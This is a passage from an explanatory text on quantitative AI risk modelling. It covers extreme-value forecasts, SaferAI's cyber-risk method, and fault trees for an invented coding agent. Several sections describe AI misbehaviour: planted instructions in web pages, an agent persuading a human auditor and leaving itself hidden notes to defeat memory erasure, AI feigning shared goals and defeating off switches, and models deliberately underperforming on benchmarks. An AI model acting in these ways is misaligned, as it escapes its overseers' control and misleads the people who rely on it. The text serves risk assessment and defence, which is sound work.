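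As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour one time in a million (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. The developer could forecast these rates from a test in which the behaviour never occurred.

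To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as a test set and forecast the results for much larger sets of the remaining queries, whose elicitation probabilities they could measure. For comparison, they repeated the forecasts with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

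| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

For the worst query, the extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a system that it should hold back.

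In these tests, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute. A coding agent can delete data with many different commands, so its developer would have to run each task repeatedly. When Jones and colleagues tried this with 10,000 queries and 100 to 500 answers to each, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

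Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose that answer under the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose it. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

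The most useful of these forecasts for a fault tree is the chance of at least one failure in a given number of tasks. A factor of 20 is a large error, but without the forecast the developer would have only an upper bound. The forecasts covered sets of queries up to about a thousand times larger than the test set and drawn from the same source. They are therefore better suited to misreadings than to planted instructions, because attackers will change their wording once they learn what works.

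### Records of similar systems

Records are most useful for events largely unaffected by a new AI model, such as a failed backup. The analyst still has to check that the recorded event matches the one in the tree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the firm Invenio IT that 58% of backups fail during recovery. Using 58% instead of 1 in 50 in the coding-agent tree would raise expected losses from 0.12 to about 3.5 a month. But the estimate includes backups infected with malware, and ransomware gangs deliberately attack backups, which a coding agent would not normally do. A customer's own restore tests would be better evidence than either figure.

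Murray and colleagues needed records to estimate how much damage ransomware gangs would do without useful AI. For gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies, they multiplied four factors:

10 gangs × 200 attacks each a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8m damage ≈ $102m a year

The number of attacks was hard to find. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of an assumed 3,000 attackers. Murray and colleagues suspected that such counts included every phishing email or scan for weaknesses. They wanted to count only attacks in which a gang had tried to exploit a weakness, so they made three estimates: 150 a year from the amount of work ten people could do, 350 from the number of successful attacks per person, and 400 from the income a gang would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75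 to 500.

The estimates of 350 and 400 attacks both assume that about 10% succeed. If Murray and colleagues had used the 6.4% from their own model, the estimates would have been about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range they gave. Even for an established crime with plenty of published statistics, the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of several.

### SaferAI's six-step method

The ransomware estimate is one application of a method that SaferAI, a research organisation specialising in AI risk management, published in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps.

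1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities in cybersecurity. The cyber study covers nine, chosen for their past frequency, their realism and the help that AI might give.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability of success splits further into tactics, such as gaining access and moving through the network. All the tactics must succeed, as under an AND gate.
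3. Estimate these factors for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate what an AI model can do. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by simulation.

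The fifth step is expert elicitation, which follows the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies within the range. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert privately makes a second estimate. Asking experts for their confidence is meant to counter the usual tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

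Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted worked only on this scenario. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used five "simulated experts", which were the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing fictional specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked their estimates for implausible values.

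The sixth step uses Beta distributions for probabilities, because these always lie between 0 and 1, and a related distribution called PERT for quantities such as the number of attackers. The mean of a PERT distribution is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A computer then draws a value for every factor from its distribution, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results reflects the combined uncertainty in all the inputs. SaferAI takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that an expert's pessimistic estimates for different factors stay together.

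### What the cyber study estimated

The following estimates are for the ransomware scenario and come from the simulated experts. They assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI available in October 2025.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of gaining access | 18% | 66% | 93% |
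| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total damage per year | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |

The highest figure for total damage is about 200 times the lowest. For a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30m to $2.9bn, with a most likely value of $196m. These ranges express uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method does not model rare, extremely costly attacks separately, and that modelling them separately would probably make the estimates more accurate.

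AI may have made a difference even though the $103m is almost the same as the baseline of $102m. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103m is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean must be well above it. When Murray and colleagues compared means, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

In the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to lower the risk. The rationale given was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean without changing the best guess. For example, a PERT distribution with values of 1, 10 and 100 has a mean of 23.5, while one with 5, 10 and 15 has a mean of 10. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the simulated experts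 expressed uncertainty.

### People and simulated experts

Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues found that the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

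The human experts were not consistent either. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges, because the disagreement is a reason for doubt. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did.

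The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' average estimates did not contain this logical error. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one language model played all five.

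Murray and colleagues report several checks that favour the simulated experts. The model could identify which Cybench tasks were harder, and it changed its estimates sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. Its reasoning was also similar to that of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show that the estimates respond to relevant information, but a model could pass them all and still give estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten. The human experts may also be wrong, and no one has measured the true values.

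Language models appeal to SaferAI because human experts are scarce and a full study requires thousands of estimates. It argues that the models need only match people to be useful, and expects them to improve. For now, analysts could reasonably use them to find out which factors deserve a human expert's time. An analyst should not treat agreement among the models as a reason to narrow the range in a fault tree.

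### Can a benchmark score predict harm?

The human and simulated experts disagreed partly about the benchmarks. The simulated experts doubted that a model able to solve all of Cybench would help real attackers much, because Cybench consists entirely of exercises. This objection also applies to the method as a whole, because no data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs or their chance of success, so the link depends on judgement at every point.

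Some of the links are weak. The cyber study uses Cybench to estimate the size of ransom payments because some Cybench tasks involve encryption, and better encryption might strengthen a gang's bargaining position. Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. They had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, although one of the nine scenarios is a phishing scheme. A score can also understate what a model can do if testers don't draw out its full ability or the model deliberately underperforms.

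Murray and colleagues reply that the alternatives have worse gaps. An experiment could compare attackers with and without AI, but it would be expensive, could cover only existing models and would be impossible for something like state espionage. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and experts can consider scores that no model has yet reached. Publishing numbers also lets critics say exactly which estimate they reject. These are good reasons to try the method, but they do not make the estimates accurate, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

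Publishing predictions before an experiment and then comparing them with the results would give better evidence, and SaferAI hopes to do this. It also predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks once models can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to notice a rise that large. Attributing the rise to AI would still be difficult, because the models and the attackers' habits are changing at the same time.

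A developer can avoid much of this dispute by testing something closer to the basic event. For example, the developer can count the coding agent's destructive commands directly rather than infer them from a general coding score. Benchmarks are more useful for events the developer can't test, such as an attacker writing a planted instruction that works.

### Simulating the coding-agent tree

Monte Carlo simulation is also a better way to combine the coding agent's test results than entering an upper bound for every event. Suppose the developer considers every failure rate equally likely before testing. After n trials without a failure, the rate has a Beta distribution with a mean of 1/(n + 2). The mean is about 3.3 in 10,000 for misreadings after 3,000 clean tasks, and 1 in 8 for backup failures after six successful restores.

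Each draw takes one value from each distribution, while the rate of planted instructions stays fixed at 1 in 10,000 and the failure rate of human approval at 1 in 10. With enough draws, the expected losses at 100,000 tasks a month settle at the values in the first row below. The other rows show the effect of more testing if the additional tests also find no failures.

| Evidence | Mean losses per month | 95th percentile |
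|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tasks and 6 restores | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 tasks and 6 restores | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 tasks and 150 restores | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The 95th percentile of 1.9 is less than half the 4.3 that came from combining the two upper bounds. The table also shows that raising the number of restores from six to 150 would reduce the 95th percentile far more than running another 3,000 agent tasks, and it would probably cost less. Before running any tests, a developer can repeat this calculation with different assumed results to decide which tests to run.

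More simulation draws cannot correct a bad input. If the test tasks were too easy, for example, the distribution for misreadings will be narrow and wrong. The simulation also draws the two rates independently, which understates the risk if customers who make ambiguous requests also tend to have poor backups.

### When to report a range or a band

With only six restores, the 5th percentile is 0.02 losses a month, so the simulated results run from one loss in about four years to nearly two a month. Reporting only the mean of 0.54 would hide that range. When the evidence is this weak, it can be more honest to report an order of magnitude or a band, such as "between 0.01 and 1 a month", than a single figure. Wisakanto and colleagues take this approach, and Murray and colleagues describe their system as a matrix that combines levels of severity with bands of likelihood, each covering orders of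 magnitude.

Bands are easier to defend when an estimate rests mainly on judgement, when experts differ by a factor of ten or more, or when another equally reasonable definition would greatly change the count, as with the ransomware attempts. They also suit decisions that require only a rough answer. For example, if a developer will not accept more than one loss in six months, a plausible range of one in 100 years to one in ten years is precise enough.

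A point value with a range is better than a band when the developer has counted failures in a realistic test or wants to compare safeguards. A safeguard that halves the risk may leave the result in the same band, so the improvement would not show. Bands also create artificial differences at their edges. With a boundary at 1 in 1,000, rates of 1 in 900 and 1 in 1,100 fall in different bands, while 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 9,000 fall in the same one.

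Using bands as inputs makes this worse. If an analyst knows each of three inputs to an AND gate only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of 1,000. It is therefore better to keep the full distributions throughout the calculation and convert only the final result into a band. If that band crosses the developer's limit, the developer should gather more evidence before relying on the estimate. The coding agent's band crosses the limit of one loss in six months when there are only six restores, but with 150 successful restores, the 95th percentile would fall below that limit.

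## Shared causes and missing branches

The restore tests for the invented coding agent check the backup only when nothing else has gone wrong. A real loss begins when an agent with access to the production database issues a destructive command, and the backup may be much less reliable then.

### One password for two systems

Suppose the password that lets the agent into the production database also opens the storage where the customer keeps its backups. Some destructive commands will then delete both copies. If two in seven do so, and the backup still fails one time in fifty for ordinary reasons, the probability that the backup fails given the earlier events is

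1 − (5/7 × 0.98) = 0.3

The AND gate needs this conditional probability instead of the original 0.02:

0.0006 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000018

At 100,000 tasks a month, expected losses rise from 0.12 to 1.8, and the chance of at least one loss in a month rises from about 11% to about 83%.

Human approval may depend on the earlier events too. An agent that has misread a task will probably also summarise its commands wrongly. If reviewers read only those summaries, they might approve half of the destructive commands instead of a tenth.

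| Situation | Approval fails | Backup fails | Expected losses a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Shared password | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 83% |
| Shared password, and reviewers rely on the agent's summary | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9 | over 99.9% |

Restore tests would give the same results with or without the shared password, because nobody attacks the backup during them. Even if we knew exactly how often each of the three events happens on its own, expected losses could be anywhere from zero, if the two barriers never fail together on a destructive command, to 60 a month, if they always fail together.

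The developer could measure the conditional probability by copying a customer's system, logging in with the agent's password, deleting everything within reach and then trying to restore the data. A simple fix, giving the backups a separate password, would cut expected losses from 1.8 to 0.12 a month, while preventing the agent from ever misreading a task would cut them only to 0.3.

### Common-cause models and their data

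The shared password is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several basic events happen together. IAEA's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992), a guide for nuclear plants, uses the term for shared causes that the tree does not show explicitly. An analyst who knows about the password can add it to the tree as its own event and use a common-cause model for shared causes they suspect but cannot list.

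Nuclear engineers look for similarities that could make components fail together, such as the same design, installation or maintenance. Two AI monitors built on the same language model might also fail together.

The simplest of these models is the beta-factor model. It splits the failure probability Q of each component into an independent part and a shared part, where β is the shared fraction:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

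The model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. For two components, the probability that both fail is then approximately

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Suppose a customer keeps several backups, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from shared causes.

| Number of backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |
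| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0020 |

The third backup would reduce the risk fiftyfold if the backups were independent, but with the shared causes it reduces the risk by only about 14%, because adding similar backups can't bring the probability below βQ, or 0.002. A different kind of backup, such as one on a disconnected disk, would reduce the customer's risk more.

The NRC considers the beta-factor model useful when information on common causes is scarce, since it needs only one number besides the ordinary failure rate. For its own plant models, the agency uses the alpha-factor model, which also covers causes that disable part of a group. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components failed:

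α_k = (events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events)

Suppose records of customers with three backups show 100 failure events, of which 90 affected one backup, six affected two and four affected all three. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The NRC's formula for three components then gives a probability of 0.0008 that all three fail. The beta-factor model gives a higher probability, 0.0020, from the same records because it treats every shared failure as a failure of all three.

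These counts take years to collect. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the industry's failure reports for common causes and code each event into a database, which the NRC uses to estimate the factors. Analysts are still refining the estimates. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that risk assessments of US nuclear plants treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk.

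AI safeguards have no comparable record, but a developer can get some of the counts from tests. Suppose two monitoring models check the same 1,000 destructive commands, and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss about ten commands. If both miss 60, the second monitor stops only 40 of the 100 commands that get past the first, so the tree should use 0.6 instead of 0.1 as the probability that the second monitor misses a command the first has missed.

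Beta and alpha factors suit groups of similar components, but not the coding agent's barriers, because a reviewer and a backup have different failure rates and few causes of failure in common. The analyst instead has to identify the shared causes and estimate their effect on each barrier.

### Converting the tree to a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can include shared causes. Bobbio showed in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks* that any fault tree converts directly into one. Each basic event becomes a node with its own probability, and each gate becomes a node with a probability table. For an AND gate, the table gives the output a probability of 1 if all the inputs occur and 0 otherwise. At this stage, the network gives the same answer as the tree.

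The analyst can then add arrows between events that influence each other, and replace some of the ones and zeros with probabilities in between. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) list "noisy" gates, which use such probabilities, among the improvements on fault trees, along with events that can take more than two states. A noisy gate would suit a condition such as Uber's lax oversight of its operators, which made inattention more likely but was not necessary for it.

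For the coding agent, the analyst would add a node for the shared password, with an arrow to the backup's failure. Suppose 20% of customers have a shared password. The probability of a failed backup, given the earlier events, is then

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

This gives an average of about 0.46 losses a month per customer. The network can also be used to infer the cause of a loss. If a customer loses data, the probability that it had a shared password is 0.06/0.076, or 79%, so an investigator should check the passwords first.

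The new node needs two kinds of data. An audit of customers' settings would give the 20%, and the deletion test on a copied system would give the 0.3. The amount of data needed grows fast with more causes, because a node that depends on n yes-or-no events needs 2^n conditional probabilities, which is eight for three causes and 1,024 for ten. Jackson and colleagues report that large networks are hard to compute and that well-calibrated numbers for them are hard to get from experts.

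Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, note that analysts usually take the probabilities from historical data or choose values to explore hypothetical scenarios. They propose building probabilistic models of AI risk from news reports of incidents. News reports can help analysts decide which events to connect, but two hazards that often appear together in the news may not occur together as often in practice.

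The arrows are assumptions too, which Touzet and colleagues warn can be hard to validate. If the analyst knows only that two risks tend to rise together, Touzet and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that describes how variables move together but not which causes which. But choosing a suitable copula is difficult, and with little data on joint failures there may be no good way to distinguish between candidates.

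### An estimate of losing control of AI

A June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed shows how much can depend on these choices. It uses a bow-tie diagram to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The diagram's fault tree contains six threats, each with two or three barriers. The table gives the most likely value for each input.

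| Threat | Probability of threat | Barriers and their probability of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power and model size 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Safety testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.0% |
| AI only pretends to share human goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
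| AI's values become fixed | 12% | Oversight of its values 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switches | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant off switches 60%, limits on computing power and model size 40% | 2.2% |
| People turn AI into a weapon | 10% | Vetting and licensing of users 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Each result is the product of the figures in its row, as under an AND gate. Adding the results treats the threats as mutually exclusive and gives 12.4% before rounding. Instead of these single values, the preprint uses triangular distributions, which rise linearly from the lowest plausible value to the most likely one and fall linearly to the highest. Sampling from these distributions in 1,000 rounds of Monte Carlo simulation gives the median of 12.8%.

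The preprint takes its inputs from expert surveys, books, reports and online discussions. According to its notes, several of the figures appear in no source and were inferred from more general remarks. The range for every barrier in the fault tree is the most likely value plus or minus ten percentage points, so the ranges look more like a convention than a measure of how much is known about each barrier.

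### Barriers that fail together

The simulation draws every barrier's chance of failing independently, although four barriers appear under more than one threat. Limits on computing power and model size, for example, appear under three. In the same round, the simulation might give those limits a 32% chance of failing against an AI that improves itself and a 48% chance against one that seeks power, even though the limits are the same.

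A more serious problem is that barriers against the same threat may fail together. An AI that can deceive its monitors may well also pretend to accept correction. If the barriers against each threat fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow, only the most reliable barrier in each row provides any protection. The most likely values then add up to about 38% instead of 12.4%. That is an upper limit on the effect of dependence, not a better estimate, but it comes from the preprint's own figures and lies far outside its interval.

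### Why the interval is too narrow

Independent draws also make the interval narrower, even if the central estimate is right. Suppose the six results are equally uncertain, each with a standard deviation of σ. If they vary independently, some will be too high when others are too low, and the errors partly cancel. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is

√(6σ²) ≈ 2.4σ

If all six are too high or too low together, the errors don't cancel, and the standard deviations add up to 6σ. The total is then √6, or about 2.4, times as uncertain as it would be if the errors were independent. Widening the preprint's interval by this factor gives a range of about 9% to 17%.

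The preprint's sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion. Setting the probabilities of all six threats to their lowest values lowers the estimate to 8.2%, and setting them to their highest raises it to 17.9%. This range is three times as wide as the 90% interval, though the two are not directly comparable because all six probabilities are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Still, a reader who saw only the interval would not expect the estimate to change this much.

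The repeated barriers explain only a small part of the difference. With the published ranges, drawing one value for each repeated barrier in every round would widen the interval by about a fifth. Letting the probabilities of the six threats rise and fall together would nearly double its width.

There is good reason to think the six threats rise and fall together, since all of them require very capable AI. The preprint cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 65% chance that building such systems will be possible and financially feasible before 2070. If it isn't, the risk is close to zero, so an average risk of 12.8% implies a risk of about 20% if it is. Both figures are well outside the interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

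The preprint attributes the narrow interval to consistency and robustness in the model, but also warns that correlated failures could raise the risk. It contrasts the interval with a survey in which experts' estimates ranged from 10% to 80%. Even with no new knowledge about AI, adding more uncertain threats to the tree and drawing each independently would make the interval narrower still relative to the total.

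### Branches missing from the tree

The preprint lists the accidental emergence of dangerous AI among the risks it leaves out. If that could lead to a loss of control, it belongs in the tree as a seventh threat. The preprint also excludes misuse that does not involve a loss of control. That risk belongs in a tree with a different top event.

Leaving out a branch under an OR gate can lower the total but never raise it, because P(A or B) is never less than P(A). The total is therefore a lower bound if the rest of the tree is correct. Leaving out a barrier, however, makes the total too high. A published total may combine both errors with inaccurate probabilities, so the 12.8% is not a guaranteed minimum.

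The lower the calculated risk, the more easily a missing branch can exceed it. The coding-agent tree gives 1.2 losses per million tasks because three things have to go wrong. Suppose the agent can also lose data in a way that bypasses both the reviewer and the backup. If this happens once in 100,000 tasks, it adds one expected loss a month to the original 0.12. The developer's 3,000 test tasks would have about a 97% chance of missing it.

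The list of possible branches for an AI system is long and disorganised. Jackson and colleagues cite the many overlapping entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, as evidence that these risks are much less standardised than those in other industries. They think current methods cannot handle so many interacting variables. This is less of a problem for a tree with a narrow top event, such as the loss of one customer's data, than for one that covers every way humans might lose control of AI.

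As with reactor models, real incidents that fit no branch are a sign that the tree is incomplete, but they give only a rough idea of how much risk is missing. If five of 20 incidents fit no branch, multiplying the estimated risk by 20/15 would be a crude correction, because people may be least likely to recognise and report such incidents.

### Attackers and defences that change

The coding-agent tree gives planted instructions a fixed probability, but attackers learn from failure. In Touzet and colleagues' phishing example, the first 100 failed attempts influence how the attacker designs the next one. A model that treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

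If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 10%. If the attacker improves enough to double the success rate after every 25 attempts, the chance rises to about 31%.

Attackers can also create dependence between the events under an AND gate. Someone who knows about both barriers can word the planted instruction so that the resulting command looks routine to a reviewer, and have the agent delete the backups first. If half of these commands get past the reviewer and 80% of the approved ones destroy the backups, planted instructions cause

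0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 4

expected losses a month, compared with 0.02 in the original tree. The agent is no easier to trick than before, and attackers are no more active.

If the developer starts filtering web pages for hidden instructions, attackers may put them in emails or code comments instead. The tree's ranking of events then overstates the filter's benefit, because it holds the probability of attack by other routes fixed. Misreadings don't raise this problem, because an agent that misreads requests isn't looking for a way around the fix.

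According to Jackson and colleagues, established frameworks for cybersecurity threats assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. These frameworks do not cover AI systems that attack autonomously, or rapid growth in what AI can do. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models continually with new evaluations, incidents and results from red teams (groups that attack a system to test it). For a branch that involves attackers, it would be sensible to record the date of each estimate and the defences in place at the time, and to repeat the attack tests after every change in the attackers or the defences.

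### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped develop STPA, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so an analyst cannot establish it by examining components in isolation. An accident may result from the way components interact, even when each works as designed.

Suppose a customer asks the coding agent to remove duplicate records. The agent removes every record that meets the customer's definition of a duplicate, including some that the customer will need. The reviewer correctly confirms that the command matches the request. The backup system deletes copies after 30 days, as the customer configured. Forty days later, someone notices that records are missing, but no backup still contains them. The data is lost even though the agent, the reviewer and the backup system all worked as intended.

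The original tree has no branch for this loss, but an analyst could add one by joining three conditions with an AND gate: the definition of a duplicate is too broad, nobody notices the damage within 30 days, and no older copies exist. The gate can join them even though none is a component failure. The Tempe tree also contains such a condition, since Volvo's emergency braking was off by design. Leveson's objection therefore applies most strongly to the search for branches. An analyst who asks how each component could fail will probably never think of the 30-day limit.

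Feedback is harder to fit into a fault tree. If reviewers see the agent make no mistakes for months, they may check less carefully, and managers may give the agent more permissions. Each change makes the next more likely. A fault tree has no natural way to represent this loop, although the analyst can recalculate the tree with new probabilities at each stage.

### STPA applied to an AI company

STPA searches for such interactions by mapping who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tested it on a scenario that other researchers had used to sketch a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the scenario, an AI company does its own research using an AI agent that it does not fully trust. The agent can read and write code and browse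 the web, and the company wants to prevent it from sending secret code to outsiders. Other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work.

The method has four stages.

1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrated on one of 18 hazards, the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders.
2. Draw the control structure, including people, teams and software.
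3. For each control action, ask whether it could be unsafe if it is missing, if someone takes it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

Mylius described four unsafe actions in detail. In one, the security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown, because managers want to finish an urgent project and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to accept malicious work. The other two concern the agent's memory, which the company erases between tasks so that the agent cannot plan an attack over several sessions. A software bug could stop the erasure from working, or the agent could leave itself notes by making small changes to files it may edit.

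The notes would work even if the erasure function did exactly what its designers intended, so an analyst who listed only failures of that function would find the bug but not the notes.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and that addressing some of them explicitly would strengthen the original safety case. The evidence for this is limited, because the safety case was a sketch that did not aim to be complete and the study covers one threat in a hypothetical company. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and nobody analysed the same system with a fault tree for comparison. There is some evidence from a real system in a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google says finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

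STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Mylius accepts that the method is qualitative but argues that expert judgement may be the best available approach when data is sparse, since quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. That is a fair defence of using STPA to find hazards, but a developer with a limited budget still has to choose between separating the passwords and retraining the reviewers, and a list of scenarios does not show which would prevent more losses.

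An analyst can combine the two methods by using STPA to find branches, writing each scenario as a combination of events and then looking for evidence on their probabilities. Pressure to finish a project might appear in several branches, because it can delay a shutdown, shorten testing and hurry reviewers all at once. The analyst should therefore treat it as a common cause. Some of the new events will be easy to measure. For the missing duplicates, the customer could count how many of its past data errors went unnoticed for more than 30 days.

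## Whether estimates from past failures hold for a new system

A developer that has built a fault tree for one coding agent can use it as a starting point for the next version, since the customers, their databases and their backups may all stay the same. But the model is new, and the people who supervise it will adjust to how it behaves. How much of the old tree still applies depends on whether the developer wants to reuse its structure, the failure rates of the barriers or the rates at which the model misbehaves.

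### The conditions for transfer

The fault tree's structure holds for a new system if the same paths lead to the harm, the same barriers stand in the way, and there are no new paths. A developer can check much of this before release, without counting failures, by comparing the two systems' permissions, tools and settings. For instance, if the next version of the coding agent also manages the customer's backups, the old tree lacks a branch in which the agent deletes them.

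A barrier's past failure rate holds for a new system if the barrier is the same and faces the same demands. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) explains that a system fails when the load on it exceeds its capacity, so its failure rate depends on both. The designers of the first nuclear power plants had no records for some of their parts, and their best substitute was experience with reactors in US Navy submarines. Paté-Cornell considers such data relevant but imperfect, and says test data are more valuable when the tested part and its surroundings are closer to the real ones.

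The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) calculates that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the generators at once. Even if the 1 in 10 rate were accurate for ordinary years, it would have been useless for estimating failures in a year with a tsunami.

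The load on a person who approves the coding agent's commands depends on how many commands there are and how convincing they look, and both can change with the model. A backup is less sensitive to a change of model, provided that the agent can't reach it, because restoring a database is the same job whichever agent deleted it.

The rate at which a model misbehaves holds only for that model on the same kind of inputs, not for its successor. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it. Developers therefore have no design from which to predict how new training will change the model's errors. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that even an unchanged model's behaviour in the laboratory can give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. A new version can also change several basic events at once, because capabilities tend to improve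 together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing malware and therefore probably also good at evading detection.

### A successor to the coding agent

Suppose the developer of the invented coding agent releases a successor that misreads tasks one-tenth as often, so the customer gives it 1,000,000 tasks a month instead of 100,000. The reviewers now see many more requests, a much smaller share of which are dangerous. They become less careful, as Uber's operator did, and approve three in ten destructive commands instead of one in ten. The successor is as likely as the original to follow a planted instruction, and the backup is the same.

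| | Original agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the task | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Agent follows a planted instruction | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human approval fails | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Backup fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
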